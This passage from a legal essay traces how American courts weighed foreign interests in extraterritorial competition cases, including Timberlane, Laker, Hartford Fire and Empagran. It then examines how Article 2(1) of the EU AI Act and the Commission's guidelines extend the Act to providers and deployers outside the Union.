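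### The Honduran dispute, factor by factor

The Ninth Circuit sent the *Timberlane* case back to Williams, who ruled on it in October 1983, when section 403 was still a draft. The ruling follows Choy's approach, but its findings can be sorted under the eight factors of section 403.

The territorial link was weak because almost everything had happened in Honduras. Timberlane's ventures may have made some sales in Puerto Rico and negotiated others in Florida, but Williams doubted that such a tiny quantity of Honduran pine could have affected American commerce. Any harm to competition fell mainly on Honduras and, to a much smaller degree, the Caribbean.

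The parties' nationality was the best argument for applying American law, since an Oregon partnership was suing a Californian bank. Williams, however, saw the case as a complaint by the Lima firm against staff of the bank's Honduran branch. The Americans on both sides had an interest only through companies they owned.

Section 403 considers the importance and acceptance of the regulation. Competition law is important to the United States, but the Honduran government stated that its own law did not recognise Timberlane's theory. The conduct in question was debt collection, and both countries allow a lender to enforce a valid mortgage.

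Expectations also favoured Honduran law. Both American businesses had chosen to operate under it, and the bank had relied on a Honduran mortgage when it lent. Williams thought it unfair to expose the bank to triple damages, the remedy in American competition suits, merely because it was American.

The dispute had little importance for the international system as a whole, but the tradition of respecting foreign judgments was relevant because Honduran courts had already ruled on the mortgage and the equipment. Williams would have had to examine how those courts had worked.

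Honduras had a clear interest of its own, because it regulated its lumber industry heavily and its courts had spent years on the dispute. Williams found no difference between the two countries' laws on the rights of a secured lender, but expected an American trial to create "needless tensions".

Williams dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 1984. The appeals court also thought that most of the factors favoured Honduras. It gave more weight than Williams had to the potential conflict with Honduran economic policy, and found that only the parties' citizenship and, slightly, the prospects of enforcement favoured American law.

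This was a fairly easy test of the method, because the effect on American commerce was so slight that little weighed against the Honduran interests. Williams also held that Timberlane lacked standing to sue, and thought it would probably have lost on the merits. A court would find the weighing much harder if the effects at home were large and the foreign government had a serious policy at stake, as in *Hartford Fire*.

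### What the section leaves open

Section 403 does not rank or weight its factors. The commentary and Lowenfeld's explanation help a little by placing a conflict of policies above a mere overlap of interests, but nothing indicates whether nationality counts for more than expectations, or whether three weak factors outweigh a strong one. In *Timberlane*, a judge who gave more weight to the parties' nationality could have kept the case without misreading the list.

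The factors also have no common unit of measurement. The American interest in *Timberlane* was a quantity of lumber, which a court could in principle measure, while the Honduran interest was largely respect for its courts and its control of an industry. A judge who says that one outweighs the other is therefore reporting an impression.

The section also has no rule on who must supply evidence of the foreign interest. Williams required the plaintiff to establish jurisdiction, but plaintiffs have every reason to play down another country's interest, and defendants to exaggerate it. A foreign government can state its own interest, as Honduras did in a diplomatic note. It objected that the suit relied on legal ideas unknown in Honduras, reopened a matter its courts had settled, and concerned a state-regulated industry. Williams gave the note little independent weight, because somebody had solicited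 it and other governments had protested far more vehemently against other American cases. That may have been sensible in this case, but it is an awkward principle, because a small country that depends on American goodwill might keep its protest mild however strongly it felt.

Lowenfeld, who later worked for the British defendants in *Hartford Fire*, distrusts both foreign governments that tell American courts they have a strong interest and Americans who pass judgment on how other countries regulate. Lowenfeld suggests asking whether the other state has a demonstrable set of values and priorities that American law would impair. This test is better than counting protests, but it is hard to apply. A government might order companies to make an agreement, approve it, decline to veto it within thirty days, or leave the matter to an industry committee. Each shows less official involvement than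 the one before, and Lowenfeld does not say when the foreign interest becomes too weak to count.

Williams was uneasy about the whole exercise and called the judiciary the "most ill-equipped branch" of government to assess effects on foreign policy.

### Law or courtesy

The sharpest dispute during the drafting was about whether any of this was law. The previous restatement, of 1965, had a similar list in its section 40, but it applied only when two states with jurisdiction required inconsistent conduct, and each state then had to consider in good faith moderating its enforcement. The 1981 draft of section 403, quoted by Gans, instead made the factors "an element in determining whether the state has jurisdiction as a matter of law". A state that failed the test would therefore have no authority to regulate.

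The drafters deliberately avoided the word "comity", Lowenfeld explains, because it suggested discretion or even political judgment, whereas they thought of reasonableness as a legal obligation. The choice affects whether courts should defer to the government. The Justice Department held that they should, once it had considered foreign interests and decided to bring a case. But if reasonableness is a legal limit, a court must check the government's conclusion for itself, as Lowenfeld believed it should.

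In *Harold Maier, Comity, and the Foreign Relations Restatement*, Lowenfeld recalls that some critics thought section 403 would legitimise American meddling abroad, while others thought it would constrain the American government. The second fear became acute in 1982, when the United States tried to impede construction of a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, to punish the Soviet Union for the crackdown in Poland. It claimed authority over foreign firms in foreign countries because they used technology licensed from American companies. That summer the State Department's Legal Adviser urged the American Law Institute to withdraw section 403, fearing that it would limit the government's freedom. The United States later backed down, which Lowenfeld takes as confirmation that its action had been unreasonable and therefore unlawful.

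Harold Maier, another professor of international law, instead saw the episode as a conflict that diplomacy had resolved after some months. He first objected that section 403 balanced the interests of State A against those of State B and paid too little attention to the needs of the international system as a whole. Factors (e) and (f) partly address this, but Maier wanted judges to see themselves as coordinating national power for the benefit of all states. Lowenfeld replied that this went well beyond the drafters' mandate, "even if we had known how". Maier's later objection seems stronger. He argued that balancing fairly describes how governments bargain over conflicting claims, but that governments should do it rather than courts.

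Karl Meessen, a German professor, was one of six international advisers whom the Institute appointed in 1982, when much of the drafting was already done. *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement* (Meessen 1988) points out that a restatement isn't binding and is persuasive only as far as it reflects a consensus. Agreement among American lawyers may be enough for American law, and the Institute's members adopted the text unanimously in May 1986, but a rule of international law also needs acceptance abroad. Meessen also doubts that one set of links could serve every field of law. In export control, for instance, a state's best claim may rest on the origin of the product, which section 402 does not mention.

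Foreign governments were already using the drafts, and Meessen cites the European Communities' protest of August 1982 against the pipeline measures as an example. That protest is better evidence for Lowenfeld's view than the American retreat, which allied pressure could explain without any legal rule. But a government can cite a limit against another state without accepting that limit for itself, and Meessen expected foreign governments to examine section 403 much more carefully once others invoked it against them.

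Section 403 was presented as a rule of international law but cited almost no practice except American cases, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog, whose author helped to draft the Restatement (Fourth). Those cases were weak support for a legal duty, because Choy had described the weighing in *Timberlane* as a matter of "international comity and fairness". Gans concluded that section 403 misstated the law and was unwise as a proposal, and preferred the older approach, which left courts free to abstain and left more to diplomacy.

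The critics seem to have been right about custom. Lowenfeld's argument that courts should apply a legal limit of their own was a good reason to create such a rule, but not evidence that states had already accepted one.

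## What happened when courts tried to balance

A federal appeals court in Washington considered a draft of section 403 three years before it was finalized, and declined to follow it. The Supreme Court addressed the question in 1993 and 2004. Neither decision expressly overruled *Timberlane*, but together they left judges little room to weigh one country's interests against another's in a particular case.

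### Rival injunctions

Laker Airways, a British company, carried up to one in seven transatlantic passengers before it went into liquidation. It sued in Washington under the Sherman Act, alleging that American, British and other foreign airlines had conspired to put it out of business. The D.C. Circuit's *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* (1984) recounts what followed. Three months after Laker filed, foreign airlines asked the High Court in London to forbid it to continue. After some interim orders, the judge refused. The British government then used its blocking statute, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, to prohibit companies doing business in Britain, except American airlines, from complying with American competition measures in the matter. The English Court of Appeal ordered Laker to drop its suit against the British airlines because they could not hand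 over documents and so could no longer defend themselves properly.

The trial judge in Washington had meanwhile barred the other defendants from seeking the same help in London. Two of them, the Dutch airline KLM and the Belgian airline Sabena, appealed. The appeals court upheld the order by two to one, in an opinion by Judge Wilkey. He found that both countries had jurisdiction, so the court had to decide whether to compare their claims and give way if Britain's was more reasonable.

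In *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines*, Wilkey argued against balancing by going through the factors in the draft. Some of them, such as effects in the United States, had already been counted, because they gave the country jurisdiction in the first place. Others, such as another state's interest and the likelihood of conflict, showed only that two states disagreed. A judge would therefore have to decide the case on the remaining factors, which were political. One of these was justified expectations. Laker's creditors were justified in relying on American competition law if that law was desirable, but the two governments disagreed about whether it was. A judge also could not rank the importance of the policy to each country, since the conflict existed only because both thought it crucial.

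The objection about expectations is probably the best of these. It shows that what looks like a question of fact can depend on the outcome of the dispute it is supposed to help resolve.

Wilkey also doubted that judges could be neutral. National constitutions and statutes create domestic courts mainly to enforce national law, and a court in doubt will tend to prefer its own country's law. Balancing would also have required evidence and submissions from both governments, and there was no time to gather them when a foreign court might end the case within days. Wilkey also thought that governments would have less reason to negotiate if American courts gave way to a law designed to defeat American law. Governments had already negotiated treaties on overlapping taxes, and the United States and Australia had signed an agreement on competition cases in 1982.

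*Laker* was an unusually hard case for balancing, because Britain had defined its interest as stopping the American suit. Wilkey relied on this when he called balancing unsuitable where one law exists to thwart the other. His reasoning is weaker in the ordinary case, where two states regulate the same company and neither is trying to block the other's law.

Judge Starr dissented, although he agreed that the United States had jurisdiction and that a court may protect that jurisdiction with an injunction. This injunction barred KLM and Sabena from contesting the suit in any court in the world, including their own countries' courts, and Starr thought comity required something narrower. Britain was emphatically interested in the suit, while the American government had said nothing, so he also wanted the trial judge to ask for its views. That form of weighing is modest and workable but flawed,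 because Congress had made private suits a major part of enforcement, and the government's silence therefore did not show that the United States had no interest.

### A count of outcomes

Judge Wilkey argued in *Laker Airways Ltd. v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* that judges who balance nearly always keep the case. If so, balancing offers foreign states very little. "When push comes to shove," he wrote, "the domestic forum is rarely unseated." Among the decisions that had adopted balancing, he found none in which a court gave up American jurisdiction when the American interest was more than trivial.

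The notes to the opinion cite three dismissals as examples. In one, the effects on American commerce were speculative and insubstantial, and in the other two the courts found no effects. All three cases would have failed an ordinary effects test. Another example suggests that balancing can even extend a law's reach. A trial judge in New York weighed the interests in a dispute between a Canadian bank and a credit card association and decided to keep the case. The appeals court dismissed it without weighing interests, because the alleged effects were not anticompetitive enough for the Sherman Act to apply.

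The count is some evidence of bias, but it covers only a handful of decisions from the eight years after *Timberlane*, and a judge assembled it to support a conclusion. Unbiased judges would have produced the same record if the American interest really was stronger whenever it was substantial. The final *Timberlane* ruling, nine months after the count, fits the pattern, since the court deferred to Honduras in a case with almost no American effect. Disputes over evidence held abroad need separate study because, as Lowenfeld notes, bank secrecy and similar laws raise somewhat different questions.

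### The London reinsurers

*Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) was a better test, because both countries had a good deal at stake. Insurance companies buy reinsurance to pass on part of their risk, and many American insurers bought theirs in London. In 1988 nineteen state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs sued American insurers and London reinsurers in San Francisco. They alleged that the reinsurers had agreed to stop backing policies that covered any harm occurring during the policy period, however late the claim arrived. Asbestos claims had shown how costly such policies could be. The reinsurers had also allegedly agreed to exclude pollution. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's (1993) summary of the complaint, pollution cover then became almost unobtainable for most Californian buyers of liability insurance.

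The reinsurers did not deny that their conduct had direct and substantial effects in the United States, but argued that it was lawful in England and complied with a system of regulation and self-regulation that Parliament had set up. As *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* recounts, both lower courts applied the *Timberlane* factors and found a significant conflict with English law and policy. Judge Schwarzer, in the trial court, dismissed the claims because nothing outweighed that conflict. The Ninth Circuit reinstated them because the effects on American commerce were significant, foreseeable and intended. It found that every factor except the conflict favoured American jurisdiction.

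Two courts applied the same list of factors to the same facts and reached opposite results. In the ruling that the appeals court reversed, Schwarzer had weighed the interests and deferred to a foreign state despite substantial effects in the United States. Wilkey had found no decision of that kind in 1984.

Even the foreign governments that supported the reinsurers disagreed about whether courts should balance interests. The Transnational Litigation Blog reports that Britain endorsed section 403 and told the Supreme Court that international law required balancing all the factors. Canada argued that the state where the conduct took place should always prevail in a conflict, without any balancing.

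### Souter's question

The Supreme Court decided for the plaintiffs on this point by five votes to four. Justice Souter began with the effects test, which the Court now treated as settled for foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. On comity, he saw only one substantial question, whether there was a "true conflict" between American and British law. The phrase came from Justice Blackmun's separate opinion in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a dispute over evidence held in France. British law allowed the reinsurers' agreements but did not require them, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws by not making the agreements. Souter therefore found no conflict and saw no need to consider other reasons for restraint.

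This test is much easier to apply than a list of factors, but it gives no weight to a country's decision to leave companies free to choose. Suppose American law let a developer train an AI model without outside testing, while European law required the testing. The developer could obey both laws by having the model tested, so on Souter's reasoning the laws would not conflict, even if Congress had deliberately chosen not to require tests. The approach also gives a government that wants American courts to hold back an incentive to order its companies to do what American law forbids, because permitting it is not enough.

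Lowenfeld's main criticism is that Souter misread the *Restatement*. To support the narrow definition of conflict, Souter quoted the official commentary to section 403 about a person who can comply with the laws of both states. In the commentary, those words limit only subsection (3), the duty to defer when two reasonable rules clash. Souter introduced them with his own phrase, "No conflict exists, for these purposes". He thus applied a limit on the last stage to the whole inquiry and left out the earlier weighing of another state's interests and policies.

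Lowenfeld is right about the text, but it doesn't follow that Britain should have won, and Lowenfeld was less certain than the dissenting justices about how the weighing would come out. Specialists also disagreed about whether the majority had gone wrong. The comment printed directly after *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* in the same journal argued that the Court had applied the international law of jurisdiction correctly.

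### Scalia's factors

Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, did apply section 403. He relied on an old rule that courts should, where possible, read statutes in a way that doesn't violate international law, and he treated section 403 as a statement of that law. "Rarely would these factors point more clearly against application of United States law," he concluded. The conduct took place mainly in Britain, and the defendants were British. He considered Britain's interest heavy, and the American interest slight because Congress had exempted much of the insurance business from federal competition law.

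Dodge, who worked on the case as Justice Blackmun's clerk, checked this passage against the original for the Transnational Litigation Blog. The first factor is how far the activity takes place in the regulating state or has substantial effects there, but Scalia quoted only the part about where it takes place. The second is the state's links with the people it regulates or those it wants to protect, and Scalia left out the people it wants to protect. He omitted three other factors entirely: justified expectations, importance to the international system and consistency with its traditions. The insurance exemption covers business only to the extent that American states regulate it, and Dodge also doubts that they regulate reinsurance in London.

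Dodge is a longstanding critic of balancing, but anyone can check these omissions. Wilkey feared that judges would favour their own country, but Scalia's selections all favoured Britain. *Hartford Fire* is therefore poor evidence of national bias, but much better evidence that the factors do not constrain judges, who can reach either result by choosing what to emphasise. Scalia seems to have come to a similar view, writing in 2005 that adjusting a statute's geographic reach case by case was "a recipe for endless litigation and confusion".

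Lowenfeld predicted that balancing would return whenever a court found a true conflict, since the judge would still need some way to resolve it. Some lower courts have read *Hartford Fire* this way, first asking whether there is a true conflict and then applying the *Timberlane* factors if there is. In a case about Chinese vitamin C manufacturers, the Second Circuit dismissed price-fixing claims because Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. After that decision, it is hard to treat Wilkey's tally as a description of current law. The case also illustrates the incentive Souter's test creates, since the Chinese companies succeeded by arguing that their own country's law required their conduct, which the London reinsurers could not argue.

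Dodge, who thinks the Second Circuit misread *Hartford Fire*, would excuse a company only under a stricter doctrine of foreign compulsion. The company would have to show that it probably faced severe sanctions for disobeying foreign law and that it had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The Chinese companies had shown neither, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog. The good-faith requirement seems especially useful because it would deny the excuse to a company that had made no effort to escape its government's order.

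### Weighing once, in Empagran

A different cartel, mostly of European manufacturers, fixed vitamin prices around the world. *National Courts, Global Cartels* describes record fines in many countries and full cooperation among the investigating authorities. Buyers also sued, and in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), companies from Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sought damages under American law for vitamins they had bought outside the United States.

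The foreign buyers' argument depended on the word "a" in the 1982 Act, which lets the Sherman Act apply if the domestic effect of the conduct gives rise to "a claim". The cartel had raised prices in the United States, which gave American buyers a claim. The foreign buyers argued that the Act, read literally, required only that somebody have a claim, and that once somebody did, anyone the cartel had injured could sue.

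Justice Breyer thought the Act's wording ambiguous and used comity to interpret it. He wrote that courts ordinarily read ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other nations' sovereign authority. He considered interference reasonable when American law redresses harm in America, but saw little reason for American law to replace Canada's, Britain's or Japan's judgment about how to protect their own customers. Those countries also prohibited price-fixing, but nations disagreed sharply about remedies. The Pink Sheet (2004) reports that Germany, Canada and Japan were particularly worried that American triple damages would interfere with how they regulated their own markets. The Court therefore read the Act to exclude injuries abroad that are independent of the harm in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Empagran*, Breyer wrote for a majority of six, two justices agreed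 only with the result, and one did not take part.

Breyer also rejected having courts take foreign interests into account case by case, calling this "too complex to prove workable". Instead, the Court considered once how far suits over foreign injuries would intrude on other countries and what the United States would gain from them, and turned the answer into a rule for all cases. A judge applying that rule has to determine where the plaintiff was injured and whether the injury depended on the effect in the United States, without having to estimate how much Japan cares about its vitamin market.

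A legislature can also weigh the competing interests when it drafts a statute, and can consult foreign governments first. Doing so avoids the problem in *Hartford Fire*, where the result changed with each court that considered the list of factors. It also lets companies read the rule in advance. But a rule repeats any mistake in the original weighing, and its quality depends heavily on whose interests the rule-maker considered.

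Ralf Michaels, a law professor, points to such a mistake in *Empagran* itself. The seven governments that filed briefs were all from developed countries. Breyer's question was about Canadian, British and Japanese customers, but the plaintiffs came from countries without effective competition remedies, so closing the American courts left them with no remedy anywhere. Under a case-by-case test, courts could at least have treated a buyer in Ecuador differently from one in Canada. The Court could also have written an exception for buyers with no remedy at home, although judges would then have had to assess other countries' legal systems.

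In *Empagran*, the Supreme Court did not address the buyers' alternative argument. They said the vitamin market was global, so the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in America. If so, the buyers' losses were not independent of the American effect. When markets are connected, courts must therefore still examine some facts, even under a bright-line rule.

### What the Restatement (Fourth) kept

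By 2018 the American Law Institute had three decades of experience with section 403. Its Restatement (Fourth) treats the issues that section covered separately under domestic and international law, and does not require case-by-case balancing under either.

In domestic law, section 404 restates the presumption against extraterritoriality. Section 405 keeps reasonableness as a principle for reading statutes, which the drafters took from *Empagran*. It applies only if the presumption has not already dealt with other countries' interests. For example, in 2014 the Second Circuit held that American securities law did not cover certain transactions even though they took place in the United States. Other appeals courts have rejected that approach, and the Supreme Court has not built on *Empagran*'s principle. On the Transnational Litigation Blog, Dodge calls the attempt to create an alternative to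 the presumption a failed experiment.

The genuine connection that section 407 requires under international law is usually territory, effects, nationality or another familiar ground, but the wording allows new grounds if states come to accept them. The drafters found too little state practice to conclude that international law also requires balancing.

Ryngaert, who agrees, had found only two decisions that supported reasonableness as a rule of international law: a German merger decision of 1982 and *Empagran*. In 1988, by contrast, the European Court of Justice refused to consider comity in a case about foreign wood pulp producers, because doing so would call the Community's own jurisdiction into question. Another scholar, David Massey, predicted in 1997 that enough practice might exist to establish the rule by the time a fourth *Restatement* appeared, but it did not.

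The facts of *Hartford Fire* illustrate Ryngaert's worry that judges who apply section 405 will start from American interests. A court could apply American law to protect American insurance buyers, even though Britain already regulated the reinsurers, without having to ask whose interest was greater. Ryngaert would instead base reasonableness on general principles, which do not depend on uniform practice. The law of the sea already has a similar requirement, since a coastal state must have due regard to other states' rights in the waters off its shores.

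The disagreement extends to *Empagran*. Breyer wrote that the rule of interpretation reflected principles of customary international law, and Ryngaert takes this as a sign that the Court was trying to avoid breaching that law. Dodge answers on the Transnational Litigation Blog that no such customary rule exists, despite what Breyer wrote. The evidence Ryngaert himself collected seems to support Dodge on that point.

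Dodge replies to the wider objection that section 407 keeps a form of reasonableness. Wilkey made a similar suggestion in 1984, in a note to *Laker*. He read the draft of section 403 narrowly, as requiring only that a state's own links to the dispute be strong enough, without comparing them to other states' links. Such a requirement excludes weak claims, but it would not have helped in *Laker* or *Hartford Fire*, because both countries in each case had a genuine connection to the conduct.

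### Judges or governments

If neither country's claim is weak, somebody has to decide whose law gives way, or whether both should apply. Dodge (1998) argues for judicial unilateralism, which would leave such conflicts to governments. The argument combines two of Wilkey's points, that judges are badly placed to compare national policies and that their restraint removes the pressure on governments to negotiate. McKinnon (1994), in *Federal Judicial and Legislative Jurisdiction over Entities Abroad*, reaches a similar position from the standpoint of business. Companies could not plan around tests that differed between courts, so McKinnon wanted Congress to make courts presume that American competition law applies abroad.

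Not all defenders of balancing claim that judges do it well. Gerber called it an important step towards a workable system but not a solution by itself. Lowenfeld held that courts must enforce a legal limit themselves, but this assumes that such a limit exists, and the evidence from state practice is mostly against it. Without a legal duty, the defenders have to show that judges get better results by weighing interests than governments do by bargaining.

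The vitamins case offers some support for Dodge. Competition authorities that might once have protested worked together against the cartel, under agreements to assist each other and share information. Decades of American pressure may have helped to produce those agreements. They may also have come about because other countries adopted competition laws for their own reasons and then had cartels to prosecute. The history fits both explanations. The same governments were still objecting to private American suits in 2004.

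The unilateralist argument is weak for private suits, because the litigants who cause the conflict have no power to settle it between states. In *Laker*, the air services treaty between the United States and Britain provided for negotiation and arbitration, but apparently neither government had asked for arbitration by the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the airlines remained subject to contradictory orders. The argument is stronger when a public authority enforces the law, because the government that brings the case can also negotiate over it or drop it.

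## How the EU AI Act reaches providers outside the Union

Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies to a company outside the Union if it supplies an AI system or a general-purpose AI model in the Union, or if somebody in the Union uses the output of its AI system. An authority only has to establish whether those facts exist, because the European legislature chose them in advance, much as the Supreme Court fixed one rule for foreign injuries in *Empagran*.

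The rest of the Act sets out what a covered company must do. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires labels on some AI-generated content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and contains the frontier AI rules on testing, incident reporting and security.

### Supply on the Union market

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market in the Union, or put AI systems into service there, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". According to *Recital 21*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, the same rules apply to European and foreign providers to create a level playing field and protect people's rights across the Union.

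Article 3 defines the terms. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

- **AI system:** a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- **General-purpose AI model:** a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. A chatbot is a system, and the model behind it is usually a general-purpose model.
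- **Provider:** a person, company or public body that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, free or for payment.
- **Placing on the market:** first making a system or model available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity.
- **Putting into service:** supplying a system to a deployer for first use in the Union, or first using one's own system there, for its intended purpose.
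- **Deployer:** a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

None of these definitions refers to the place of training, the number of customers or any harm. A Californian company that offers a model in France and sells one subscription has placed the model on the Union market, just as a company with ten million French subscribers has. A model can come under the Act only by being placed on the market, because the definition of putting into service covers only systems.

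Apart from the output trigger, the rest of Article 2(1) mostly concerns people inside the Union. A French bank that uses an American system is a deployer with its own duties. Importers, distributors and the representatives whom foreign providers appoint in the Union also have duties.

### When a model counts as supplied

The European Commission enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. In July 2025 it published its interpretation of these terms in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

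Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the duties on testing and security apply. Neither threshold depends on the model's presence in Europe, so the heaviest duties can fall on a foreign developer with a handful of European customers.

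A developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the Union through a programming interface or a cloud service, uploads it to a public repository for download there, copies it onto a customer's machines, or builds it into a chatbot or a phone app. The Commission's list also includes some internal uses, so it can cover models that a developer never releases. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider.

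A model can also reach the Union market indirectly. Suppose a Californian developer licenses its model to a company in Seoul, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Germany. The Commission considers the model to be on the Union market as soon as the app is. The Californian developer is then the model's provider, even though it has never dealt with a European customer. In *Motorola*, the judges had to consider whether the effect of panels inside finished phones was "direct", but the Commission's reading has no such requirement.

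The developer can avoid this result if it has ruled out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", any supply or use of the model in the Union, even inside another company's system. If the Korean company sells the app in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the app. It would then have to meet the duties that the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists, such as documenting the training process and publishing a summary of the training data. If the model is one of the most capable, the company would also have to evaluate it for systemic risks and secure it. The company could hardly do this without the developer's help, because it did not train the model.

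It isn't obvious what makes an exclusion clear enough. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models that handle images, but allowed them to use products that others had built on those models. This exclusion would probably not satisfy the Commission, because the models could still reach the EU through an app like the Korean one.

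The exclusion is fair to developers, since they come under the Act only if they have not refused the European market. It is less satisfactory as a safety rule, because when a downstream company ignores the exclusion, the duty to test the model moves from the company best able to do it to one that probably cannot.

### Output used in the Union

Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers based outside the Union if their AI system's output is used inside it. Recital 22 explains why with an outsourcing example. A company in the Union hires a foreign contractor for work that a high-risk AI system will perform. The contractor receives data lawfully sent from the Union, runs the system abroad and sends back only the result. A bank in Madrid might send loan applications to a contractor in Bangalore and receive credit scores. The system never enters the Union, so under the market trigger alone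 the bank could avoid the Act by having the system run abroad.

Bartylla points out in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this trigger covers AI systems but not general-purpose models. This matters for frontier AI because the duties to test a model, report incidents and protect the weights are in the chapter on models. If a foreign developer keeps its model off the Union market, these duties do not apply merely because text or code from the model ends up there. The developer's chatbot is a system, however, so the company might come under the Act for its chatbot but not for the underlying model.

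Article 3 defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market or puts it into service, and both terms refer to the Union. Read literally, a foreign company that has done neither is not a provider, and the output trigger in Article 2(1)(c) could never apply to it. That reading conflicts with Recital 22, under which the Act should cover systems that nobody has placed on the market, put into service or used in the Union. A court would therefore have to read "provider" more loosely in Article 2(1)(c) than the definition allows. The output trigger applies more clearly to deployers, because their definition does not mention the Union.

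The trigger plainly covers the Texan consultant who emails an AI-drafted report to a client in Paris, because the consultant is a deployer in a third country and intended the client to use the output in the Union. However, an ordinary business report involves no banned or high-risk use, and deployers have to label only deepfakes and text published to inform the public. The consultant would still have to comply with Article 4, which requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. In theory, then, one email can subject staff training in Texas to EU law, though it is hard to imagine an authority pursuing this.

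### "Is used" and "intended to be used"

Article 2(1)(c) applies when output "is used" in the Union, whereas Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. Usually both descriptions fit, but they give different results when output reaches the Union unexpectedly. Suppose a recruitment firm in Toronto uses an AI system to rank candidates for a client's Canadian office, and the client later forwards the ranking to its branch in Lyon, which uses it to hire someone. The article's wording covers both the recruitment firm and the company that made the system, because the branch used the output in the Union, but the recital's wording covers neither, because they intended the ranking for Canada.

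The Court of Justice has long held that a recital can help interpret an unclear provision but cannot justify departing from its terms. The words "is used" are clear enough, and they do not require intention. The drafting history is ambiguous. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament had put intention into the binding text, and that negotiators moved it to the recital during the final negotiations. This could mean that they rejected the condition or kept it in a less prominent place.

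It is also unclear whose intention counts. Bartylla looks to the deployer or user, because a provider generally does not care where output goes, and thinks it enough that they know they are using the output in the Union. On that view the condition excludes very little. The branch in Lyon knows that it is using the output in the Union, so the condition would protect the recruitment firm only if the firm's own state of mind mattered. Bartylla would instead protect providers through the principle of proportionality in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, since somebody else's act triggers the rule but the provider bears most of the consequences. Bartylla argues that the Act should not bind a provider that has taken all reasonable steps, such as displaying warnings, to keep its system's output out of the Union. This resembles the exclusion that the Commission allows for models.

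Even the place of use can be uncertain. A company with headquarters abroad might run a system there to assess applicants for a job in the Union. The manager reads the score abroad, but the applicant is in the Union. Bartylla suggests a sequence of tests:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, such as the temperature of a server farm, the output is used where that environment is.
2. If another EU law covers the same activity and addresses similar risks, its own territorial reach decides. Data protection law would settle many cases, and banking or discrimination law some others.
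3. Only if neither applies does the location of the affected person decide.

Borrowing the reach of other laws makes the outcome more predictable for companies that already follow those laws. But Bartylla's server farm example shows that the trigger, use of an AI system's output in the Union, can give a very different result from an effects test. Many Europeans might depend on a service run from a foreign server farm. If the farm's AI system let the machines overheat, those Europeans would be harmed, but nobody would have used the system's output in the Union.

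The European Commission has since given its own answer for the labelling and disclosure duties in Article 50. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself make these duties apply to a foreign provider that has not entered the Union market. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* lists this limit among the additions to the draft of May 2026. National authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant. Foreign deployers are bound if they foresee that people will use the output in the Union, but not if it arrives through channels they could neither foresee nor control.

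By analogy, the recruitment firm in Toronto would fall outside the Act. The analogy is uncertain, because these guidelines are non-binding and do not cover high-risk systems. They also replace intention with foreseeability, as Congress did when it revised Hand's effects test in 1982, but Congress also required the effect to be direct and substantial.

The Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as a case in which the deployer foresees use in the Union. An advertising agency in Ohio that posts a deepfake of a local celebrity for local customers could therefore have to label it under EU law. The Commission probably had campaigns with a European audience in mind, but its wording is not limited to them.

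The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) provided that the transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready, although the duties they explain applied from 2 August 2026. By November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered the translations.

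### The 2026 amendments

The legislature amended the Act in July 2026 without settling these questions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the second and seventh paragraphs of Article 2 and adds a thirteenth, but leaves the first unchanged. Its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies, so the definitions of provider, deployer and placing on the market also stay the same.

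The amendments limit the output trigger's effect for now by postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The contractor in Bangalore, whose situation is the reason for the trigger, is therefore already covered by the Act but does not yet have to meet those requirements.

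The amendments also ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers placing such a system on the market or putting it into service. A foreign provider that has done neither in the Union may come under the Act because of its output without having violated this ban. The difficulty in the definition of "provider" therefore also affects at least one of the substantive rules.

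### Older European tests

The EU has regulated foreign companies for decades, mostly in competition law, and its earlier tests make the AI Act easier to classify.

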